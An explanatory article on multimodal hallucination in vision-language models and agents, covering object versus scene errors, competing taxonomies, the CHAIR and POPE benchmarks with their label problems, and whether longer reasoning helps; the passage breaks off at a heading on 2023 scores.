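# Multimodal hallucination in AI agents: invented objects, misread scenes and the risk to safe action

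## What multimodal hallucination is and the two forms it takes

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) takes images, video or audio as input alongside text. When asked about a photograph, it sometimes gives an answer that does not match the image. For example, it may mention a dog where there is none, or place an indoor hockey match on a frozen lake. Researchers call this multimodal hallucination. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), defines it as a text response that does not match the visual content.

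The problem grows when the model acts as well as describes. An MLLM agent repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action and sends it for execution. It may be an embodied agent, such as a physical or simulated robot, or a GUI agent, which operates a graphical user interface by reading screenshots and clicking or typing. *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu et al., 2024) lists multimodal hallucination among the security vulnerabilities of such agents and divides it into two forms: naming objects that are absent or wrong, and misrepresenting a whole scene.

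Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, trace the word "hallucination" to image super-resolution, where software sharpens a coarse picture by filling in detail that the original never recorded. In that field, convincing invented detail counts as success. Researchers on image captioning later used the word for a fault, when a caption mentioned objects that were not in the picture. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the meaning has since widened from invented objects to wrong attributes and relations and, in some recent work, to inaccuracy of any type.

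### From image to sentence to action

LLaVA, an open model that many early studies tested, shows how a picture becomes text. It has a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between them, a design that Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built on in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches 14 pixels wide and computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels yields 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. The connector, a single linear layer, converts the vectors into the format the language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments that it reads and writes. The language model then receives the converted patches and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

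Other designs change the connector. Bai and colleagues describe models that use a set of learnable queries to pull visual information out of the encoder, and one model, Fuyu-8B, that has no separate encoder and projects raw pixel patches straight into the language model. The last step is the same in all of them. The probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t})$$

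where $v$ stands for the visual input, $q$ for the question and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. All three influence the next token, and no step compares the finished sentence with the picture.

So a false word can get in in at least two ways. *Volcano* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on both. One group of researchers blamed the vision encoder, whose features can be too imprecise to anchor the text. Another found that models producing tokens misaligned with the image attended more to the preceding tokens than to the image. A model's language prior is what it expects from text patterns alone, and where $v$ is weak, the model falls back on that prior. A wrong word then becomes part of $y_{<t}$ and can make further wrong words more likely.

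Training probably makes the model rely more on the prior. Bai and colleagues explain that developers typically first train only the connector, on image-text pairs from the web, while keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. Then they tune the combined model on instructions that come with pictures. Early models had few such instructions. Sun and colleagues put LLaVA's at 150,000 synthetic dialogues, compared with more than 100 million examples for the text-only Flan models.

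An agent goes on to act, whereas a captioning system stops after producing a sentence. *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formalises the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent receives only a partial observation $o_t$ of that state and takes an action $a_t$. A transition function $T$ then determines the next state from $s_t$ and $a_t$. A partial observation might be a photograph of one corner of a room or a screenshot of the visible half of a web page.

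*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of agents built on language models, describes how an agent's beliefs lead to its actions. Because the agent cannot observe the true state, it maintains a belief state $b_t$, a running account of the situation. From $b_t$ and a goal $g$ it forms a plan $p_t$, translates the plan into the action $a_t$, perceives the result as $o_{t+1}$, and updates its belief. The loop runs from observation to claim to plan to action, and then to a new observation. The claim is whatever the belief state represents as present, whether or not the model outputs a sentence about it.

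A hallucination begins when the agent makes a false claim about the room. The agent can then reason correctly from that claim and still do the wrong thing, because $p_t$ depends on $b_t$ and not on the room itself. The next observation gives the agent a chance to correct the error, but the same model interprets that observation and may misread it too.

### Faithful to the picture, true of the world

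Bai and colleagues apply to multimodal models a distinction from research on text-only models, between factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts about the world, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the context in the input, or what the model wrote earlier. A summary that adds a claim missing from the article is unfaithful even if the claim is correct.

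Checkers compare a text-only model's output with the world or a source text, and an MLLM's output with the image. Lee and colleagues add that text-only hallucinations are often fabrications that nobody can verify, whereas multimodal hallucinations typically concern information that anyone with the picture can check. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) also treats the visual input as the "fact" that the text must not contradict.

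Whether a claim counts as a multimodal hallucination depends on what the image shows, even if the claim is true of the real scene. Suppose a photograph shows part of a kitchen, with water leaking from a pipe in the open cupboard under the sink and a bucket and a wrench on the wet tiles. A kettle stands on the worktop, a metre to the left of the frame. Asked what the photograph shows, an MLLM answers that it shows a kitchen and that a kettle stands on the worktop. The second claim is true of the room, but it is a hallucination because the photograph contains no visual evidence of a kettle. The claim happened to be correct because kitchens usually have one.

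Models can also make factual errors about images, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate class for answers that conflict with established knowledge. Their examples include a model that identifies the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids and another that judges lungs affected by COVID-19 to be healthy from an X-ray. The distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. The X-ray answer contradicts the image as well as medical knowledge, and a radiologist could point to the place. Unlike the kettle mistake, though, it would probably escape a layperson comparing the text with the image.

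Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose a way to settle such borderline cases. They define hallucination as inaccurate internal modelling of a world, in a form that the user can observe. They want evaluators to state which world they are using as the reference and to give a conflict policy, in effect a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. The kettle is a hallucination if the reference world is the photograph, but a correct guess if it is the room.

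This matters for an agent because it perceives the photograph but acts in the room. A lucky guess about what lies outside the frame may help the agent, but it cannot tell which of its guesses are right. The definition also separates hallucination from bad planning. An agent that correctly identifies the leak but then chooses the wrong tool to fix it has made a planning error, which better perception would not have prevented.

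### The two forms, and where the division comes from

He and colleagues distinguish two forms of multimodal hallucination. The first, usually called object hallucination, is content that includes objects "inconsistent with or absent from the target image". The second, which they describe as more complex, consists of "holistic misrepresentations of entire scenes or environments" and is called scene misrepresentation here.

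Both forms can arise from the kitchen photograph. Suppose one model answers, "A bucket, a mop and a wrench stand on the wet floor." There is no mop, but the rest of the sentence is right, so removing the mop would correct it. Suppose another model answers, "A bucket and a wrench stand on wet tiles by an open cupboard. The kitchen has just had a good clean." The objects it mentions are all in the picture and correctly named, but it mistakes a leak for the result of cleaning, an error that can't be traced to any single noun.

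The two mistakes would also make an agent fail in different ways. A robot that hallucinates the mop reaches for it and closes its gripper on air, which at least signals that something is wrong. A robot that misreads the wet floor as freshly cleaned waits for it to dry, and it can carry out that plan perfectly while the pipe keeps running.

So the distinction is real, but it has less basis in earlier work than the citations suggest. He et al. cite Lee et al. for the division and Sun et al. for the scene form, but neither of those papers divides hallucination into two forms.

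He and colleagues follow wording from a short review of earlier research in Lee and colleagues' paper on Volcano, a model that criticises and revises its own answers. Lee and colleagues wrote that, by 2023, researchers had mostly explored object hallucination, and that more complex forms, "such as" misrepresentations of entire scenes, had only begun to receive attention. The "such as" leaves room for other forms, but the later survey omits it and presents the example as one of two "primary forms".

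The part of the definition about objects is older still. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes objects "inconsistent with or even absent from the target image" and credits the idea to earlier computer-vision work on captions. It also notes that finer definitions could include objects' attributes, a qualification the two-form definition omits.

Sun and colleagues are further from a two-way split. They expand the older notion of object hallucination to any description unfaithful to aspects of the image, "including relations, attributes, environments, and so on". MMHal-Bench, the test they built on this definition, sorts its questions into eight types:

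- object attributes
- objects that are not there
- comparisons
- counting
- spatial relations
- the environment
- holistic description
- a remainder that includes misread text

Two of the eight test different aspects of the scene form. An environment question is about the setting. In the published example, the picture shows hockey players in an ice stadium, and the question is whether the photo was taken indoors or outdoors. LLaVA identifies the players correctly but answers that the photo was taken outdoors, on a frozen lake. This error fits He and colleagues' description of scene misrepresentation.

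A holistic-description question asks the model to describe the whole image in detail, and any false claim in the answer counts against it. In the published example, the picture shows a book, a pen and a television on a table, with a man speaking on the screen. LLaVA describes a man in a suit, with a moustache, sitting in front of the television. It has either invented a man or moved the one on the screen into the room. Sun and colleagues use "holistic" to describe how much the question asks for. In another paper, He and colleagues use the word for a kind of mistake, but a reader who follows their citation to the holistic examples will find an object hallucination.

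### Where colour, count and position belong

Many mistakes fit neither form well. A model may call the bucket red when it is blue, count two buckets, or put the wrench inside the cupboard. "Inconsistent with" could be stretched to cover a blue bucket described as red, but He and colleagues do not say whether they intend that. Most of the literature sorts such errors differently, usually into object, attribute and relation. Li and colleagues use these three classes, as do Bai and colleagues, who call the object class "category". *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) also uses them and lists both quantity and colour under attributes. Chen and colleagues use object, attribute and scene instead, and the schemes agree on little besides colour.

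| Scheme | Colour | Count | Relative position | Setting or event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, attribute, relation (Bai and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | Attribute | Attribute | Relation | Events or actions mostly under attribute; no class for setting |
| Object, attribute, scene (Chen and colleagues) | Attribute | Object | Scene | Scene |
| Eight question types (Sun and colleagues) | Object attribute | Counting | Spatial relation | Environment, for setting |
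| Objects and whole scenes (He and colleagues) | No clear place | No clear place | No clear place | Whole scene |

Position errors are the most awkward to classify because they can concern either a single object's location or the spatial relation between objects. Chen and colleagues put the first in the object class and the second in the scene class. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks hallucinations word by word, treats "door to the left of the image" as an attribute of the door and "mirror above the sink" as a relation. A misplaced door is therefore an object error for Chen and colleagues but an attribute error in *HalLoc*. Readers who compare rates of "object hallucination" across papers have to check which errors each paper counts.

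Chen and colleagues adopted their scheme because the object, attribute and relation split has no category for scene hallucination. Their complaint is fair, since "outdoors" is neither a property of a hockey player nor a relation between two of them. But their scene class is very broad. Their example is an object described as "to the right of" another when it is to the left, which is very different from misreading an entire environment. A high scene-level error rate under their definition could therefore come entirely from confusing left and right.

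*HalLoc* treats relation and scene as separate types. Because events in video unfold over time, *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (2025) sorts errors into object, scene and event. Scene covers background, location, season, time of day and weather, while event covers what happens and in what order. Colour and size move into the object class. Under this scheme, the good clean in the kitchen would count as an event error, since the model got the room right but misread what had happened in it.

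Papers use the word "event" inconsistently, as they do "scene". *Hal-Eval* (2024) also adds an event class to the usual three, but defines an event hallucination as one in which the model invents an object and then makes up its attributes, relations and actions. The share of these hallucinations rose as descriptions got longer. Under this definition, an event hallucination always includes an object hallucination, so the term does not cover errors in an answer whose nouns are all correct.

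A model can misread a scene while naming every object correctly. Chen and colleagues define scene-level hallucination in nearly these terms, reserving it for answers that get the basic information about the objects right but are wrong about the relationships between them or the setting around them. The hockey example is less clear-cut, because LLaVA's full answer mentions a frozen lake, which a strict grader could count as an invented object. Had the model stopped at "outdoors", the answer would have been just as wrong without containing any invented object. The kitchen answer is a clearer case. The bucket, wrench, tiles and cupboard it mentions are all present, but the conclusion it draws from them is false, so a checker that goes through the answer noun by noun will miss the error.

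That answer also never mentions the water running from the pipe. The two forms that He and colleagues describe don't cover omissions, because they concern only the content a model generates. Bai and colleagues do name missing objects as a failure mode, but they explain that the field pays little attention to it because people judging captions care more about correctness than completeness and rarely notice that an object is missing. That priority is reasonable for captions but works badly for agents, for which an unmentioned obstacle or warning may matter more than an invented mop. In the kitchen, leaving out the running water made the false story plausible.

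*Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a different two-way division that makes errors easier to sort. Perceptual hallucinations are claims about content that is not in the image, such as the mop. Semantic hallucinations get the attributes, relations or interpretation of visible content wrong, as with the red bucket and the good clean. Unlike the previous division, this one gives errors of colour and position a definite place, but it also puts a mistake about a bucket's colour in the same class as a missed leak.

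Most research so far has studied the object form, perhaps more because objects are easy to label than because these errors are especially common or harmful. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* restricts its experiments to objects in captions, partly because they provide the clearest ground-truth labels. Annotators are more likely to agree on whether a picture contains a mop than on whether a kitchen looks freshly cleaned.

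## Invented objects in captions and yes-or-no questions

Most measurements of object hallucination are based on two tests, CHAIR and POPE. CHAIR counts the false objects in a caption the model writes freely, while POPE has the model answer yes-or-no questions about one object at a time. Researchers still use both and have even adapted them to test the plans of household robots. Many newer benchmarks are designed to fix a weakness in one or the other.

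### Counting false objects in a caption

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has a per-object and a per-sentence version, and lower is better in both:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\text{hallucinated objects}|}{|\text{all objects mentioned}|} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}|}{|\text{all sentences}|}$$

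Suppose a photograph shows a man at a table with a laptop and a cup, and a model writes, "A man sits at a table with a laptop, a cup and a fork." The caption mentions five objects and the fork is false, so CHAIR$_i$ is 1/5, or 20%. The only sentence contains a false object, so CHAIR$_s$ is 100%. Adding a second photograph with a correct caption, "A dog sleeps on a couch," lowers CHAIR$_i$ to 1/7, about 14%, and CHAIR$_s$ to 1/2. If the first caption had also invented a spoon, CHAIR$_i$ would be 2/8, but CHAIR$_s$ would still be 1/2 because it counts captions with at least one false object, regardless of how many each contains.

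To count invented objects, a program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. The list covers the 80 object categories of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined and labelled the objects. The program then compares the mentions with both the COCO labels and the objects that people named when they captioned the same picture. When it used only one of these sources, it counted errors that the models had not made. This happened because COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people's captions leave out objects that the labels include.

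The captioning systems of 2018 were small networks that predate MLLMs. On the standard COCO test images, between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions contained a hallucinated object. A popular tuning method, training directly on CIDEr, made this worse. CIDEr scores a caption's similarity to human captions, and a caption can match most of the words people used while still mentioning a bench that is not in the image. When one system, TopDown, was tuned this way, its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR$_s$) also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

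### Objects that usually go together

Nearly every system invented a dining table more often than any other object, often after the words "sitting" or "top". Rohrbach and colleagues also saw systems add a laptop to captions for pictures of cats and a chair to captions for pictures of dogs. These errors are examples of co-occurrence bias, the tendency to report an object because it usually appears with others that are present.

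To find out where the false words came from, the researchers compared them with the predictions of two simpler models. One predicted objects from the picture alone, and the other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. For a plate of broccoli that a system had captioned "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the picture model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word model's top prediction was a fork. When the researchers removed parts of TopDown one after another, the versions that hallucinated more made errors more like the word model's. Hallucinated objects also appeared late in the captions, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word sentence, after other words that could have prompted them.

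Five years later, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* found the same tendency in early MLLMs. It ranked the COCO objects by how often they appear with a dining table, then looked at what four models invented in pictures that contained one. The ten highest-ranked objects made up between 56% and 66% of the invented objects, compared with about 12% if the models had drawn evenly from all 80 categories. But much of the excess comes from a simpler preference for common objects. Across all pictures, the ten most frequent COCO objects accounted for 42% to 55% of what the models invented. Co-occurrence with a dining table added 10 to 16 points to that.

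Pictures of a plate usually include a fork, which is probably why models learn to expect one. Because that expectation is usually right, an average over ordinary pictures probably understates the problem. A test of the bias needs pictures where the expected object is missing.

### Polling with yes-or-no questions

POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, does this. It comes from the same 2023 paper. The researchers took 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three concern objects that are present and three concern objects that are absent. POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

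- Random: any object that the image lacks.
- Popular: the objects most frequent in the whole dataset that this image lacks.
- Adversarial: the objects that most often appear with those in the image, but are missing from it.

For the man with the laptop, the question might be about a giraffe in the random version, a car in the popular version and a chair in the adversarial version.

Each version has 1,500 questions with the answer yes and 1,500 with the answer no. A model that answers yes to 1,490 of the first group and 1,470 of the second would have 1,490 true positives (TP), 10 false negatives (FN), 1,470 false positives (FP) and 30 true negatives (TN).

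$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{3000} = \frac{1520}{3000} = 50.7\%$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{1490}{2960} = 50.3\% \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{1490}{1500} = 99.3\%$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}} = 66.8\%$$

These are the published scores of mPLUG-Owl on the adversarial version, and the counts are calculated from its percentages. LLaVA answered yes to 99.1% of the same questions, and MultiModal-GPT answered yes to all of them. This is called yes-bias, the tendency to agree that an object is present whatever the picture shows.

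POPE's main score, F1, is poor at revealing a model's bias toward answering yes. Without using the image, a model that always answers yes scores 66.7%, one that answers at random scores 50%, and one that always answers no scores zero. F1 leaves out true negatives, the cases in which a model correctly says that an object is absent. The share of absent objects that a model says are present measures hallucination more directly. mPLUG-Owl said yes to 1,470 of 1,500 absent objects, or 98%.

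The same calculation shows co-occurrence bias in InstructBLIP, the best model in the 2023 comparison. In all three versions, it recognised 93% to 94% of the objects that were present. It also accepted 16% of the absent objects in the random version, 31% in the popular version and 45% in the adversarial one. The images did not change, so the increase comes from the choice of absent objects.

### Caption length, prompts and word lists

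Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between caption length and hallucination, but their captions were all short, and MLLMs write far longer ones. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* tested five models with two prompts that mean nearly the same thing, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". With the second prompt, mPLUG-Owl's captions were almost three times as long, and the share with a false object rose from 25% to 77%. The wording also changed the models' ranking. LLaVA had a lower CHAIR$_i$ than MultiModal-GPT with the first prompt and a higher one with the second.

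CHAIR$_s$ rises with caption length partly because longer captions have more chances to contain an error, even when the model is no less reliable per object. If each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being false, a caption with three objects has a $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%, chance of containing an error, and a caption with fifteen has a 54% chance. CHAIR$_i$ doesn't have this problem, yet mPLUG-Owl's also doubled, from 14.8% to 30.2%, so the extra objects were probably false more often than the first ones. Models differ a great deal, however. MiniGPT-4's captions grew nearly fivefold, but its CHAIR$_i$ rose only from 6.7% to 9.2%.

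Caption length still affects CHAIR scores in recent work. *One Token, Two Fates* (2026) reports a CHAIR$_i$ of 16.7% for the model Shikra at 64 tokens and 33.4% at 128, both with the paper's own correction method. Researchers now usually fix the prompt. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the standard procedure as a request to describe the image in detail, with a limit of 512 tokens. This removes differences in prompt wording, but a model that stops early still has an advantage. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) deals with this by also reporting recall, the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions. Recall falls if a model improves its CHAIR score by saying less.

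CHAIR can also recognise only objects on a predefined list, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out. A caption for the leaking kitchen in the previous section might read, "A bucket, a mop and a wrench stand on the wet floor." COCO has no category for any of the three, so CHAIR would find no objects in the caption and count it as free of hallucinations, even if the mop was invented.

POPE uses the same list, but its questions can cover other objects if another source supplies the labels. When the researchers used labels from SEEM, a program that finds and labels objects automatically, MiniGPT-4's F1 on adversarial questions fell from 71.4% to 62.7%. They attributed the fall to SEEM's finer labels and acknowledged that those labels may disagree with human ones. An answer marked wrong in such a test can therefore result from an error by either MiniGPT-4 or SEEM.

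They also presented POPE as less sensitive to wording than CHAIR. LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points across four phrasings of the question, compared with 3.22 for CHAIR$_i$ across four phrasings of the caption request. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered yes to almost everything. A model that always answers yes has an F1 of 66.7% whatever the wording, and LLaVA's four scores lay between 66.7% and 68.7%. Comparing models' answers with their captions gives better support for the method. InstructBLIP said that 1,303 objects were absent, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 said that 1,445 were absent, and 5 of them appeared in its captions.

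### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its answers from the COCO labels, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 images and agree on a label for each question. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, and parsley on a plate as broccoli. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Here the annotators had mostly missed something small, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

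The imbalance favours models that tend to answer yes. About 140 of the 1,500 questions labelled "yes" concern an object that is not in the image, and POPE marks a model correct for answering yes to them. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes to 54% of all questions, ranked first of 17 models on the original labels but tenth on the corrected ones. Ovis2-4B, which answered yes to 46%, moved from third to first.

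The corrections also shrink the measured effect of co-occurrence. On the original labels, Ovis2-8B wrongly accepted 22 absent objects in the random version, 74 in the popular and 132 in the adversarial. After correction, the count is 45 for the random version and averages about 94 for the other two. The gap between random and harder questions falls from nearly fivefold to about twofold. This makes sense because an object that usually accompanies the others is more likely to be in the picture, where an annotator may have overlooked it.

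For good models, bad labels can account for most of the remaining errors. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up MLLMs that inspect an image in several steps, counted 234 wrong answers on POPE among those its system gave after a single view. The corrected labels made 137 of these right and excluded 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors. The system stops after one view only when that seems safe, so these were its more reliable answers, and bad labels would account for a smaller share of the errors in a model's answers in general.

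POPE remains easy for many models even after its labels are corrected. Neuhaus and Hein report that many models get more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects right, and the top three F1 scores after correction are 94.2%, 94.1% and 94.1%. A model with 4 billion parameters ranks first, just ahead of one with 78 billion. Small differences in POPE scores are therefore no longer strong evidence of which model sees better. The researchers suggest adding DASH-B, a similar test in which the absent objects are harder to rule out.

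### Several images, relations and verbs

*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, CVPR 2026) makes the task harder by showing models several images at once. Its 3,484 questions cover the existence, number, attributes and position of objects. Some ask about absent objects that usually appear alongside those present, as POPE does, and others ask about objects that are small or partly hidden. The 29 models tested averaged 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 scored 63.1%. Both date from 2025, and newer flagship models may do better.

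The scores on existence questions are the closest to POPE:

| Model | Easy | Misleading company | Small or hidden objects | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.4% | 88.6% | 78.4% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0% | 81.5% | 80.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.0% | 76.0% | 73.6% | 28.0% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 78.0% | 23.0% | 51.8% | 28.7% |

When the other objects in a picture are misleading, the two strongest models lose less than three points, but Ovis2.5-9B's score collapses. Co-occurrence bias therefore seems largely under control in the best systems of 2025, at least for COCO-like photographs, but still severe in some open ones. All the models do worse when given more images. Every model that Min and colleagues compared did better when they asked about each picture separately and combined the answers. The models could recognise the objects one picture at a time but lost track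 of them across the set. The benchmark counts every wrong answer as hallucination, including a missed object, so its scores are lower than they would be if it counted only invented objects.

Vision-language models often make more errors on questions about how objects relate than on questions about whether they exist. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested an intervention on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, using questions whose correct answer is always no. The paper reports each improvement in percentage points and as a proportion of the original error rate, so dividing the first by the second gives the error rate before the intervention. Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly said yes to about 22% of the existence questions and 46% of the relation questions. For InternVL3-8B, the rates were about 23% and 41%. Llama-3.2-11B showed the opposite pattern,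 with 26% and 14%.

*Verb Mirage*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, tests verbs, a kind of relation, by keeping the object in each question and changing the action. For a picture of someone holding a cup, the questions are whether someone is holding a cup and whether someone is washing one. Seven models with F1 scores of 82% to 88% on POPE scored only 61% to 74% on verbs. All the models in the paper's detailed results had higher recall than precision, which again reflects a bias towards answering yes.

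The comparison exaggerates the gap, however. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the answer is yes for only about a third of the verb questions, compared with half in POPE. That lowers precision, and therefore F1, for any model that makes false positives. With equal numbers of yes and no questions, Qwen2-VL-7B's verb score would be about 82% instead of 72%. The rate at which models wrongly answer yes about absent actions doesn't depend on this balance and is still high, ranging from about 21% for MiniCPM to 71% for LLaVA-1.5. These models are older than the ones on the multi-image benchmark. Even so, a high POPE score doesn't reliably show that a model can recognize what the people in a picture are doing.

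### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used five perception tests to compare eight of these reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. Every reasoning model hallucinated more than its base model. The reasoning models also attended less to the image and more to the instruction, and this shift grew as the reasoning got longer. That fits the explanation that a long chain of text strengthens the language prior, although a correlation with attention cannot establish it.

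Reasoning models differ from other models in their training as well as in how long they reason, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. The researchers therefore varied the length of reasoning within a single model, by pushing its internal state towards the pattern typical of its longer or shorter answers. Accuracy first rose with length and then fell. The best length was greater for mathematical problems than for perception questions. Removing the content of the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy on both.

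Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps on plain existence questions. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), one model reasoned on about half of 1,000 adversarial POPE questions. Of its yes answers, 6.0% were false when it reasoned and 13.1% when it did not. The model determined when to reason, though, and may have skipped it on questions where it was less certain. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) attributes the errors to what it calls divergent thinking within the chain, whereas earlier work stressed length. *HopChain* (2026) adds that each further step is another chance to misread the picture, and that the reasoning after a misreading can look coherent.

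*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement because it tests the same models on the same pictures with different kinds of question. PVFH stands for premise-induced visual fixation hallucination. The idea goes back to the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in 1975 that a question which presupposes an object can lead witnesses to report having seen it. For each of 258 COCO images, a model picked out an object that was present and a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The researchers then asked four questions about each image. Two asked only whether an object was present, and two had a false premise because they asked about the position of an absent object.

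The benchmark covers ten models, five of them both with and without reasoning. Averages over those five are as follows:

| Question | Correct response | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where is an absent object, chosen without regard to resemblance? | There is none | 84.7% | 74.4% |
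| Where is the magazine? | There is none | 60.9% | 40.2% |

Reasoning makes almost no difference on the existence questions and helps slightly with the magazine, but it hurts when the question is worded as if the object were present. Qwen3.5-Plus dropped the most, from 74.8% to 36.8% on the last question. In more than two thirds of the errors on that question, the reasoning model had correctly answered that the same object was absent when asked about it directly.

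The written reasoning shows how this happens. When asked whether the magazine was in the upper or lower half of a picture, Qwen3.5-Plus first described "a newspaper or a large magazine", then placed the magazine in the lower half without repeating that uncertainty. When asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, it noted that the picture contained no licence plate, considered which nearby signs the user might have meant, and answered that the plate was to the right. In the second case, the model perceived the scene correctly, but the question introduced the false object. An instruction to an agent, such as "bring me the magazine", can do the same because it also presupposes that the object is there.

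Some of the effect may come from the format, which offers two positions and no option to object. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the two Qwen3-VL models are also trained separately, which raises the same problem as with base models. The Seed models avoid this problem because users can set how much they reason. More reasoning did not consistently improve their results.

The grading is also uncertain. A judge model marked the answers, and people who checked a sample without seeing its marks agreed with it on 92% of the hardest questions. When the researchers used a second judge model instead, the ranking stayed much the same, but Seed-2.0-Lite without reasoning fell from 68.6% to 54.3% on those questions. It often pointed out that the object was missing but still gave a position for a similar or hypothetical object, and the first judge scored such answers more leniently. A person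 reading such an answer would notice the correction, but it would be lost if an agent passed only the position to its next step.

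## Grading answers about whole scenes

CHAIR and POPE both reduce a picture to a list of objects, so neither can detect the error in the claim that the leaking kitchen "has just had a good clean". A freshly mopped kitchen could contain the same bucket, tiles, cupboard and wet floor. Object lists also miss errors about the order of events in a sequence of pictures. A few frames of a car parking, shown in reverse order, appear to show it leaving, although the objects are the same.

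To mark a claim about a whole scene, a grader needs to know what the picture as a whole shows. One method, used by MMHal-Bench, is to write a reference answer and have a person or another model compare its meaning with the answer under test. Another, used by HallusionBench, is to ask a yes-or-no question about the picture, then edit the picture so that the right answer changes.

### A reference answer and a judge

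MMHal-Bench contains 96 questions, 12 for each of the eight types listed earlier. Sun and colleagues took the pictures from OpenImages, a public collection, and wrote new questions so that they would not be in models' training data. They kept questions on which one version of LLaVA hallucinated. This makes the test hard, so its error rates don't measure how often models go wrong in ordinary use.

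Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4 grades the answers. It serves as the judge model, a model used to grade another model's output for hallucination. In 2023 GPT-4's public interface accepted only text, so the judge works without the picture. It receives a list of the picture's contents, the question, a reference answer written by a person and the answer to be graded. Its instructions include five worked examples and this scale:

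| | Not informative | Somewhat informative | Very informative | Very informative, with good analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hallucination | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| No hallucination | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

An answer rated below 3 counts as a hallucination. The benchmark's two main results are the average rating and the share of answers rated below 3.

Suppose the question about the kitchen is "What has happened here?" and the reference answer is "A pipe under the sink is leaking and water has spread over the floor." The list of contents includes a bucket, a wrench and a cupboard. The model answers that a bucket and a wrench stand on wet tiles by an open cupboard, and that the kitchen has just been cleaned. All the objects it mentions are on the list, but its account of the event contradicts the reference, so the answer contains a hallucination. It also gives some correct detail, so a rating of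 1 seems right, or 2 from a generous judge. A model that answered "The floor is wet, but I can't tell why" would get 3 or 4. One of the worked examples treats a similar answer this way. That answer places a photo at an airport but says that the exact location is impossible to determine.

The result depends on what the reference includes. If the question had been "Describe the image in detail" and the reference had mentioned the wet tiles but not the leak, nothing in the text would contradict the good clean. Sun and colleagues warn the judge that references may be incomplete and ask it to be cautious. Yet in another of their worked examples, they count an answer as a hallucination because it places a dog near water when the picture shows no water. Neither the contents list nor the reference in that example rules out water, so the judge has to guess whether something missing from the reference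 is also missing from the picture.

### The scores from 2023

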